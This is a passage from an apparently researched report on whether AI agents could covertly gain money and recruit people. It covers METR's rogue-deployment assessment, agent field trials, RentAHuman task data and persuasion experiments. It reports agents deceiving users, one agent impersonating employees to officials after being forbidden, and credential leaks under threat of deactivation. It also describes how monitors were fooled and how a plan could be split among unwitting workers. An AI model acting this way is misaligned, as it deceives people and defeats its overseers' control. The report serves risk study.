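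METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises evidence on what agents could do, drawn from benchmarks, the companies' own use of agents and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions.

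METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The Institute's incident happened months later but fits this pattern well. The agent went to great lengths to solve one puzzle, and the Institute reports no sign that it had planned anything for afterwards.

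Agents' opportunity to misbehave depended on how well the companies monitored them. The companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that read the researcher's notes would have discovered the plan almost immediately. Models at the time needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so they would have left such notes. METR therefore thought these models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

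METR thought a rogue deployment would not last because the agents lacked the stealth and foresight to hide one of significant scale from a company that was actively investigating, or to keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents would also have been running on the company's own computers.

A human accomplice could in principle make up for some of this weakness, as the invented technician does by leaving a machine on. But the agent would have to persuade an employee to help while the employer was searching for it, and an employee who refused could help the search.

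METR also keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 the agent both overstepped its limits and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did hide the evidence would be unlikely to get into the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

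The companies also had some influence over the assessment. Any of them could have left the exercise without METR announcing it, and they could redact private information. METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main conclusion. But the companies had no right to approve the published report, and METR stands by its findings.

METR's finding that rogue deployments would not last is the part of its assessment most likely to be out of date. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. It examined older models than those of December 2026, which can do more without writing down their reasoning. This weakens one of METR's reasons for confidence in monitoring.

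### The cases compared by the five steps

| Step | Mining on Alibaba's servers | AI Security Institute incident | METR's rogue deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Unclear, possibly a security task | Finishing an assigned task | Plausible, mostly from hard tasks |
| Money | Mining, with no known earnings | None reported | Not needed on the company's computers |
| Recruitment | None reported | Tried to deceive two maintainers and failed | Not needed to start |
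| Physical act | None reported | None reported | Not needed to start |
| Lasting effect | Team traced the activity | Institute stopped all runs within an hour of the alert | Unlikely to survive a determined shutdown |

The mining case concerns resources and the Institute's case concerns people, but as of early December 2026 no agent is known to have got money against its operators' wishes and used it to have a person act for it. METR describes no such case in the summary of its catalogue. Axios mentions that an agent built by Dan Botero, an engineer at the software company Anon, decided without prompting to look for a job. That agent looked for both money and people, but Axios doesn't report that it deceived or paid anyone.

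The lack of a combined case is only modest evidence that such cases don't happen. Of the 24 incidents METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's, which probably reflects which companies publish such details more than which models misbehave. The mining on Alibaba's servers, which is not among the 24, came to light because a firewall flagged unusual traffic and the team chose to write about it. A $99 payment from a wallet an agent has permission to use would look like ordinary business.

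Even taken together, the two incidents do not show that most of the scenario has already happened. They involved different models in different surroundings. An agent attempted recruitment in only one of them and failed, and neither incident included a physical act.

The Institute's incident is most relevant to the motive step. Theorists from Omohundro onwards have mostly explained why an AI system might seek resources or resist being switched off. The agent in July needed neither aim to spend more than a day deceiving strangers, because it was trying to solve a hard puzzle. A company that gives an agent a difficult assignment may unintentionally give it a similar motive. The Institute reports no offer of payment to the maintainers, so it is unclear whether money would have worked where an invented reviewer did not.

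## Field trials of AI agents with real money

Several people and companies have given AI agents real money to see what they would do. The owners supplied the money and usually the goal, so these trials provide little evidence about whether an agent would seek money or pursue such a goal unasked. They are better evidence of how well an agent can earn, spend and hire outside a simulation, and of how much help it gets from the people running it.

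### Truth Terminal

The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on the social network X. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, the chatbot was first trained on the "unhinged ramblings" of two Claude 3 Opus models and soon began promoting a religion based on an obscene internet meme.

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Andreessen called the money an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator, DL News reported. The bot responded by asking about a yacht, according to Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin*. When Ayrey pointed out that the grant was too small for one, the bot asked whether any sold for less.

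The bot later gained much more money from a cryptocurrency token. In October 2024 an anonymous person created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin, or token whose price depends almost entirely on the attention it gets. Someone sent a batch of the tokens to the bot's wallet, and another X user encouraged the bot to talk about them. The bot began posting about GOAT as people rushed to buy it. The total value of GOAT tokens rose above $400 million, according to IQ.wiki, and the bot's holdings, which included 1.93 million GOAT, rose to more than $832,000.

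That was about 17 times the original grant. Index.vn's headline puts the wallet at $40 million six months after the gift. Such figures are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. A holder who tried to sell a large batch of a memecoin would probably push the price down and get much less.

The bot did not control any of this money. Ayrey created its Bitcoin wallet and wrote on X that the wallet was "managed by me" and would pass to a legal entity. As long as he held the wallet, he could have overruled the bot on any purchase. He also controlled the X account and monitored its posts so he could stop a racist one, though he said he had deleted only two. He denied helping to launch GOAT. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) calls the bot autonomous, but Protos reports that Ayrey admitted it was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

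The episode shows that an AI persona can attract money from strangers without stealing it or doing paid work. Horowitz and Andreessen write that the grant gave the bot an ambition to launch a token, and a stranger then in effect helped it by making one, presumably hoping to profit. But the money came from the bot's fame, which an agent hiding from its operators would have to avoid. Truth Terminal's success is also unusual, and bots that ask for money and get none rarely make the news.

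### Andon Market

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, opened a real shop in San Francisco in April 2026. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras.

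Luna needed people before it could sell anything. According to AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*, it found contractors for painting and furniture on Yelp, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time employees. By August it had hired at least one more. Andon Labs is the legal employer, so none of the employees had a contract with Luna, and Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* quotes none.

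Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked directly, according to Método Viral's *AI opens store and hires employees all by itself*. It said that mentioning this in the job advertisement would confuse people and put off good candidates before they had read the description. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the tactic makes sense for hiring, and an agent with something worse to hide could use it too.

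This is stronger evidence that an AI can recruit people than the TaskRabbit case, because the work was physical and lasted for months, and Luna chose the applicants itself. But the applicants were joining a real company, Andon Labs, which guarantees its workers' pay and gives them full legal protections. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Anyone who doubted Luna could look up the company, and could sue it over unpaid wages. The agent in the invented example could gain some of that credibility by writing in its owner's name, but a reply or an invoice might then reach the owner.

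Luna was a lenient and forgetful manager. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action, because it had lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out in August 2026.

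Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. It also admitted that "we had to remind her to act", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The forgetting matters more than the firing for the data-centre scenario, because an agent dealing secretly with a technician has to remember for weeks what it has promised and who it has pretended to be, without reminders from its operators.

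Luna's staff also had to decide which of its requests made sense. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* interview in which one clerk said he sometimes ignored a request to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. An agent that sees a building only through cameras depends on the people inside to correct its mistakes, and people who know the place well can tell when a request is strange.

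The business has done badly. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes early visitors finding many candles and no price tags. By September the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGATE report that Slashdot quotes. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for nearly all of the drop of roughly $8,000 a month, so the balance probably leaves out some of the shop's costs, such as wages, and the real loss may be larger.

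It is hard to tell how much Luna decided alone. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asking "the Board" for help with broken tools or uncertain strategy. The SFGATE reporter thought humans still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. The dismissal fits neither description perfectly, since Luna recommended it, but people prompted the recommendation and made the final decision.

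### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, powered by Google's Gemini, manages human baristas. Mona's hiring resembled Luna's. Lichtenberg reports that Mona, the lead agent, posted job listings, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, and that the café later passed a Swedish labour inspection.

*The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the later figures are a fairer test. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of those days, the café's revenue did not exceed Mona's token costs, the charges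 for the text that the model reads and writes.

On such days, a copy's earnings *r* in the simplified growth formula for rogue agents would be no greater than its running costs *c*, even before counting rent and wages. A population of agents that relied on businesses like this one for income would not grow, even if nobody tried to shut it down.

Some of Mona's mistakes came from not understanding the kitchen. It ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. More seriously, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* also reports that Mona emailed alcohol licensing officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that the officials would respond faster to a human. After being told to stop, it did this again under a different colleague's name.

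Mona's aim was harmless, since it was dealing with a licensing office on behalf of the café it managed. But it deceived real officials even though its operators had forbidden this, so an instruction alone was a weak safeguard. Requiring a person to approve its emails to the authorities would have been a stronger one, but would have slowed the agent down.

### Cass

The mathematician Hannah Fry gave an agent a payment card in a smaller trial, which she presented in a video in May 2026. She built the agent with Brendan Maginnis, the chief executive of Sourcery AI, and an engineer called Ali, using the open-source software OpenClaw, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*. The agent named itself Cass, short for Cassandra.

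Cass was good at writing to people but much worse at shopping. When asked to report a pothole in Greenwich, it found the right contact details, emailed the council and wrote to Fry's member of parliament. When Fry's team asked it to buy paperclips, it ran up more than $100 in AI model fees and never completed the purchase. In *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, tapen explains that the software sent the model the entire chat history again for every decision.

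This makes long tasks expensive. Suppose that each step adds *k* words to the history. The model then has to read *k* words at the first step, 2*k* at the second and so on, which for *N* steps comes to

*k* × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2

When an agent rereads its full history at each step, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the amount it reads, so two weeks of messages to a technician could become expensive. The agent can save money by keeping short notes instead, but it risks losing something it needs, as Luna lost its attendance policy.

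Fry's team also asked Cass to start a business. Cass designed novelty mugs, opened an online shop and emailed a *Guardian* journalist to promote them. It could contact strangers for almost nothing, but PulseAugur's *AI agent with credit card fails, leaks passwords, and wastes money* reports that the business earned no revenue.

Cass also fell for social engineering. When threatened with deactivation, it gave away access keys, usernames and passwords, according to PulseAugur's *AI agent with credit card leaks passwords, reveals security risks*. Claw Times reports that Cass posted all its credentials on a public website.

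This could mean that Cass wanted to survive, but it could equally mean that Cass treated the threat as an urgent instruction and tried to be helpful. A single demonstration can't separate the two explanations. The leak is clearer evidence that an agent with money is a target, since anyone who tricks it into revealing the secret key to a wallet can take everything in the wallet. The technician in the invented example could also cheat the agent, by taking the payments and doing nothing or by demanding more money to keep quiet, and the agent probably couldn't go to the police.

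### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic's office vending machine allows a comparison over a longer period. In *Project Vend*, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small fridge and some baskets of goods, and Andon Labs employees restocked them. A later version at *The Wall Street Journal* gave away its entire inventory after reporters manipulated it. By June 2026, however, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told *Fortune* that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that he didn't think humans could do much better. His company builds these agents, and he gave no profit figures in the interview.

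Fortune ran its own trial before that interview. About 25 of its editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and then tried to make it fail. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that presented a request as officially approved. It did clearly better than the agent that had given away its stock. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

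Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Petersson joked about a self-preservation instinct. But refusing may have been the correct response, because a customer has no authority to shut down a shop's software. A request from Andon Labs would have been a better test of self-preservation.

A more capable model may also get better terms from people without their noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded real possessions on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget. The employees with weaker models got worse deals but did not notice. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so the result may not hold for strangers. If it does hold, a technician might not realise how little an agent was paying for a risky favour.

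Newer models have improved at simple trading, but there is little evidence yet that they can support themselves by running ordinary businesses. FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* reports that Andon Labs opened its shop because vending machines had become "too easy" for leading models. Luna's model is older than those that lead the simulated Vending-Bench rankings, and a newer one might choose better stock. Leading models also lost money in Andon Labs' 15 real businesses, but that trial lasted 77 hours, which is too short to show that they would fail over a year.

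The agent in the data-centre scenario doesn't need to make a profit, because its owner may have supplied the money. Luna's $100,000 would cover payments of $99 a day for more than 1,000 days. This evidence suggests that an agent with funds and a legitimate business behind it can already hire people, but that earning those funds honestly is harder.

The agents also relied on people to hold accounts and enter into contracts for them. Ayrey held Truth Terminal's wallet, Andon Labs signed the lease and employed the staff, and Cass used a card from Fry's team. Ayrey, Andon Labs and Fry's team could each have cut off their agent's money. An agent acting against its owner would have to misuse the owner's accounts without the owner noticing, or find someone else willing to let it act in their name.

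That kind of access is becoming easier to get. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced a research preview of Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents with email, phone and banking tools. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, says that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Yet in Andon Labs' own shop, people had to remind the agent of its rules and check its decision before anyone lost a job. A business that used such a platform without similar checks might not notice if its agent hired an extra person, and the new worker would see a real company's name on the contract.

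## Market data on what people are hired to do through software

In those trials, agents hired people through businesses that their owners had set up. RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets an agent hire strangers without a business. Its founders, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, designed it for AI agents that need something done in the physical world. Many of its job listings are public, so researchers can see what clients ask for, how much they offer and how many people apply.

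### From posting to payment

Workers on RentAHuman create profiles with their location, skills and hourly rate. An agent can search the profiles and message someone, or post a public task, which the site calls a bounty (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). Workers apply for the task and the client chooses among them. Agents can connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to the site, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. People can also post tasks through ordinary web pages.

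The site holds the client's money in escrow until the client approves the work. The worker sends proof, such as a photograph tagged with the time and place, and an agent can check the proof and release the money itself. Because the client judges the evidence, escrow can cover physical work that a smart contract could not confirm, but the worker has to trust the client.

Sources differ on how clients pay. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that workers received stablecoins at launch. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) is a first-hand account by an Iranian lawyer, who found ordinary card and bank transfers on the payment page but could not take jobs when signing up from Iran. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* lists cards, the stablecoin USDC, and spending controls for wallets. An agent acting against its owner's wishes would be harder to trace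 if it could pay in USDC from its own wallet.

### What 303 tasks asked for

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar analysed all 303 tasks publicly visible on the afternoon of 20 February 2026. Account identifiers showed that 204 tasks came through the website and 99 (32.7%) through programmatic channels, 52 of them through the API and 47 through MCP. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings at about $1 million each.

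Two coders separately judged whether each task was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones into six kinds of abuse. Their agreement on relevance was 0.86 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
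| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The median price for the whole market was $25, though the paper's abstract gives this as the price of these abuses. Four of the six kinds of abuse were much cheaper.

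Most of the 12 tasks coded as reconnaissance look harmless. Seven were calls to a public library, and another was the Pepsi errand in Barcelona. A more worrying task was to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face. The coders saw only the task descriptions, as a worker would, so they couldn't know what the client planned to do with the results.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules for signs such as shared passwords, contact outside the site, or openings for many workers at a low price. Together they flagged 52 tasks (17.2%), and the researchers counted 51 of these as real abuse. This suggests that the site could have caught crude fraud with little effort, although the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks, so they would probably make more mistakes on new ones. The rule about many workers at a low price flagged 35 of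 the 52, but it would not flag a request for one technician to do one job at a normal price.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The six kinds add up to 35 tasks, not 51, and the paper doesn't explain the other 16. It also reports that the coders disagreed on 24 tasks. If each coder had flagged about 51 tasks, that many disagreements would put kappa at about 0.72, which is fairly good agreement but clearly below 0.86.

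This level of abuse is not unusual for online work. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from 2011 and 2012 that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where people hire other people. The client used the ordinary website in the two examples of fraud that they describe most fully, the bulk email accounts and the job interviews.

### Who was hiring

A task posted through a programmatic channel doesn't necessarily come from an AI agent acting alone, because a person can write a short program that posts tasks or tell an agent exactly what to post. The 99 tasks also came from only 28 accounts and keys, so a few busy clients could account for much of the pattern.

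There is decent evidence that software posted the tasks. One MCP account posted 20 tasks, with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three display names, including "Claude". Some tasks required workers to send results to an address that works only on the client's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. But this evidence doesn't show who decided what to ask for.

The case most relevant to loss of control is an account called "Cursor Agent", which posted seven software and design tasks. The name suggests that an AI coding assistant was passing parts of its work to people. Mehta and Deshkumar think this could have happened without the developer's knowledge, which would make it unsanctioned hiring. But anyone can choose a display name, and the researchers could not rule out that a person ran the account.

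Workers had even less information, and no reliable way of telling whether a client was a person or a program. They could read the description, the price and a name that the client could change. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that used a programmatic channel. Of the remaining three, two were labelled "other" and one "founder".

By the end of May, the labels had become somewhat more informative. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that offered actual tasks. Of these, 676 were labeled human, 72 agent or bot, and 31 "other". The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 display names. In October, Liteplo told El País that people post most of the listings and that the site can distinguish them because users identify themselves (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire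 a human*). Labels of this kind help count honest clients but offer no protection against an AI system posing as a person.

Clients often learned a good deal about the workers. In YeckehZaare's data, 30.9% of tasks asked for proof of the worker's identity and 37.1% asked for a photograph. The data also show that 48.5% of tasks involved physical action, rising to 75% among those with an agent or bot label. The 75% figure is only suggestive, because 30 of the 72 labelled tasks were field research and a handful of clients posted most of them. Mehta and Deshkumar found far less physical work in February. They put on-site tasks at 8.3% of the total but also report only 14 of them, which would be under 5%. They seem to have relied on whether a listing allowed remote work, while YeckehZaare's coders read the descriptions.

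### How many jobs people completed

According to the paper's text, the February tasks attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per task, but the paper's breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. By either count, workers were eager but very few got hired.

The paper says that 295 of the 303 tasks were at least partly filled. This can't be right, because it also lists 168 tasks as open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 appears to be the number of filled places for workers, and a single task can offer hundreds of places. The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places in total, so clients had filled about 2.4% of them, though another part of the paper puts the rate at 0.8%. Nine tasks, mostly social media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the 295 filled places.

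Of the 37 tasks with the status "completed", 35 showed no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some clients take the work without paying. To test the process, one of them followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. One attempt is weak evidence that the practice is widespread, and a task could also be marked "completed" with no filled places because the client closed a listing they no longer wanted.

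Reporters had similar results. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports earning nothing. Becher describes what was probably the same attempt, by Reece Rogers of Wired, which shares a publisher with Ars Technica. Rogers heard nothing from agents, even after cutting the price to $5 an hour, and found that people were closely managing supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own AI start-ups. In October, workers were still complaining of few offers and trouble getting paid, according to Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*.

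The site itself advertises much larger numbers. Its home page claimed more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, up from about 590,000 in March. Tani said in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if a different person did each one, fewer than 1% of registered workers had found work. The March figure of 11,300 active bounties may count places for workers rather than separate tasks. On the day of the February study, the home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of places in the 303 tasks.

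Revenue is also a poor measure of hiring. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* profile, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. The site charges workers $9.99 a month for a verified account, so about 2,000 subscriptions would have produced that sum even if no jobs were completed.

By late May, clients had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks that YeckehZaare studied. Rival sites were almost empty. Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none. In August, Human Pages had none and GoHireHumans had four.

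The market has too few clients for its workers, so an agent that really paid would have many applicants to choose from for a simple errand. Some people also applied for jobs that looked suspicious. The listing for help with one-time passcodes drew 79 applications and one of those for bulk email accounts drew 87, compared with the median of 29. Applying takes little effort, though, and some applicants may not have read the description closely or may have been bots.

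### Harmless errands with a hidden purpose

In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, Pérez Colomé reports. In Budapest, Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site, paid another person $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job."

As far as anyone knows, both jobs were harmless, but they show that a client doesn't always have to explain a task or say who is behind it. A worker who sees only a place, an action and a price has no particular reason to ask what the action is for, and so could help an AI system without knowing it.

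A client can hide even more by dividing a plan among several people. JURIST gives the hypothetical example of a stalker who tells an AI agent to find out someone's daily routine. The agent hires several strangers, each of whom reports one ordinary fact, such as which car is parked at a certain address. Only the agent and the stalker see all the reports, so none of the workers knows enough to object, and in Krook's terms each would probably be an innocent agent. Screening each listing separately would not help much. The site would have to compare tasks from the same client, who could make that harder by using several accounts.

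Neither dataset contains a confirmed case of a plan divided in this way. The seven library calls look similar, because a program collected small facts from separate workers, but it was collecting only opening hours. A real case might look just as ordinary, so the lack of a confirmed one is weak reassurance.

Dividing a plan also makes it more fragile. If a plan needs ten errands and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed at the first attempt is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The agent can post a failed errand again, but this takes time and involves another person who might report it.

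Some acts can't be divided. In the data-centre scenario, hired strangers might gather information about the building, but the agent would still need someone with permission to enter the room and touch the machine. The request might look like routine work to a technician, but technicians know what the machines are for and what their employer's rules are, so the purpose is harder to hide from them than from someone walking in circles outside a city hall.

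The market data contain almost nothing about workers who use access their employer has given them, and none of the six kinds of abuse involves them. The closest example is the offer of $60 an hour to attend job interviews and daily team meetings under another person's profile, which would place an impostor in a company rather than recruit an existing employee. Criminals do bribe trusted staff, but these listings don't show what the bribes cost or how often they work.

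Workers on RentAHuman are also looking for odd jobs from strangers, and most have little to lose by accepting one. A technician who did the same favour at work could lose their salary and career. The $25 median and the number of applicants are therefore poor guides to how much a technician would charge and how many would agree.

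## Experiments on whether people do what an AI asks

Experiments measure how often people agree to an AI system's request more directly than job listings do, because researchers decide who hears from an AI model, a person or neither. Researchers can't ethically pay technicians to break their employers' rules, so they use quizzes, petitions, small donations and dice rolls.

### Changing answers and opinions

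In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. 180 people took it alone, 354 chatted with a person who earned money by steering them towards a particular answer, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the same aim. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders.

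Those rates include questions on which the persuader argued for the correct answer. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a person. These figures overstate the effect of persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders' did.

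Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point per question. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. People who saw through a human persuader showed no such drop. A technician who exchanges messages with an agent for two weeks would have many chances to catch it in a lie.

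The results also depend on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders, although it was better at promoting wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found similar disagreement among studies and attributed much of it to differences in context.

The largest experiments concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults, then compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift them by 15.9 points. Giving a model personal information about its listener added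 less than one point, so an agent might gain little from researching a technician's views. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested newer models against 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. But when the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

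The invented agent poses as a person, so it would have to accept similar limits or risk revealing that it is an AI. It would lose the advantage of writing a great deal very quickly, but it could still be as persuasive as a highly trained human.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion doesn't necessarily lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Some first talked about the petition with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group talked with an AI about something unrelated. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

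The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was practically zero (0.05). Results about opinions are therefore a poor guide to whether a technician would do what an AI asks. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A technician doesn't already want to keep an old AI model running, but may well like being helpful or earning extra money.

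Clicking a link is an even smaller act. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested deceptive emails on 101 people in four groups. Emails that an AI system wrote and personalised without human help got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as emails by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for the control emails. With groups this small, a rate of 54% could be off by about 20 points in either direction. A click takes a second and doesn't require going to a locked room, so these rates are better evidence of whether an AI could get a technician's attention than of whether it could get the technician to do the job.

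In a study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, some with professional fundraisers, and some with an AI about an unrelated subject. On average, people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more than those who discussed the unrelated subject, and people who talked with a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and found no remaining effect from either kind of conversation. An AI agent that persuaded someone to help would probably need to make its request soon afterwards.

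Another study, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), used a larger prize. It entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would donate if they won. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People who consulted ChatGPT-5.5 pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who consulted another person and £30.40 for those who got no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, even though people rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

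The size of the prize may not explain this result, because each person had only a chance of winning it. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to advise people rather than persuade them, and it endorsed what they already wanted to do in 87% of conversations. An agent with its own goal would behave differently. The study does show that people can trust an AI without doing anything new because of it.

Google DeepMind tested models that had a hidden goal. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) assigned 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India either to talk with Gemini 3 Pro or to read one-sided information cards. Participants then chose whether to commit part of a small bonus to an investment, a political cause or a health supplement. Talking with the model made people significantly more likely to commit money to the investment than reading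 the cards did, but not to the political cause or the supplement.

The researchers also told some copies of the model to use manipulative tactics. These copies did so in 30.3% of their replies on political topics, compared with 8.8% for copies given only the hidden goal. In most comparisons, the extra manipulation made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Software that scans messages for manipulative language could miss an agent that influences people without it. The differences between topics also make it risky to predict how people would respond to a request at work, which the study didn't test.

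### Cheating for money

The technician in the invented example may have to break a rule to earn the fee. Economists often study this kind of temptation with a die. A participant rolls it in private, reports the number and can earn more by reporting a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5. If a share *d* of the group always reports a six and everyone else tells the truth, the expected average is

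3.5 × (1 − *d*) + 6 × *d* = 3.5 + 2.5*d*

If everyone who lied reported a six, an average of 4.5 would mean that 40% of the group were lying. This is a simplification, because some people lie only a little and report a four or a five.

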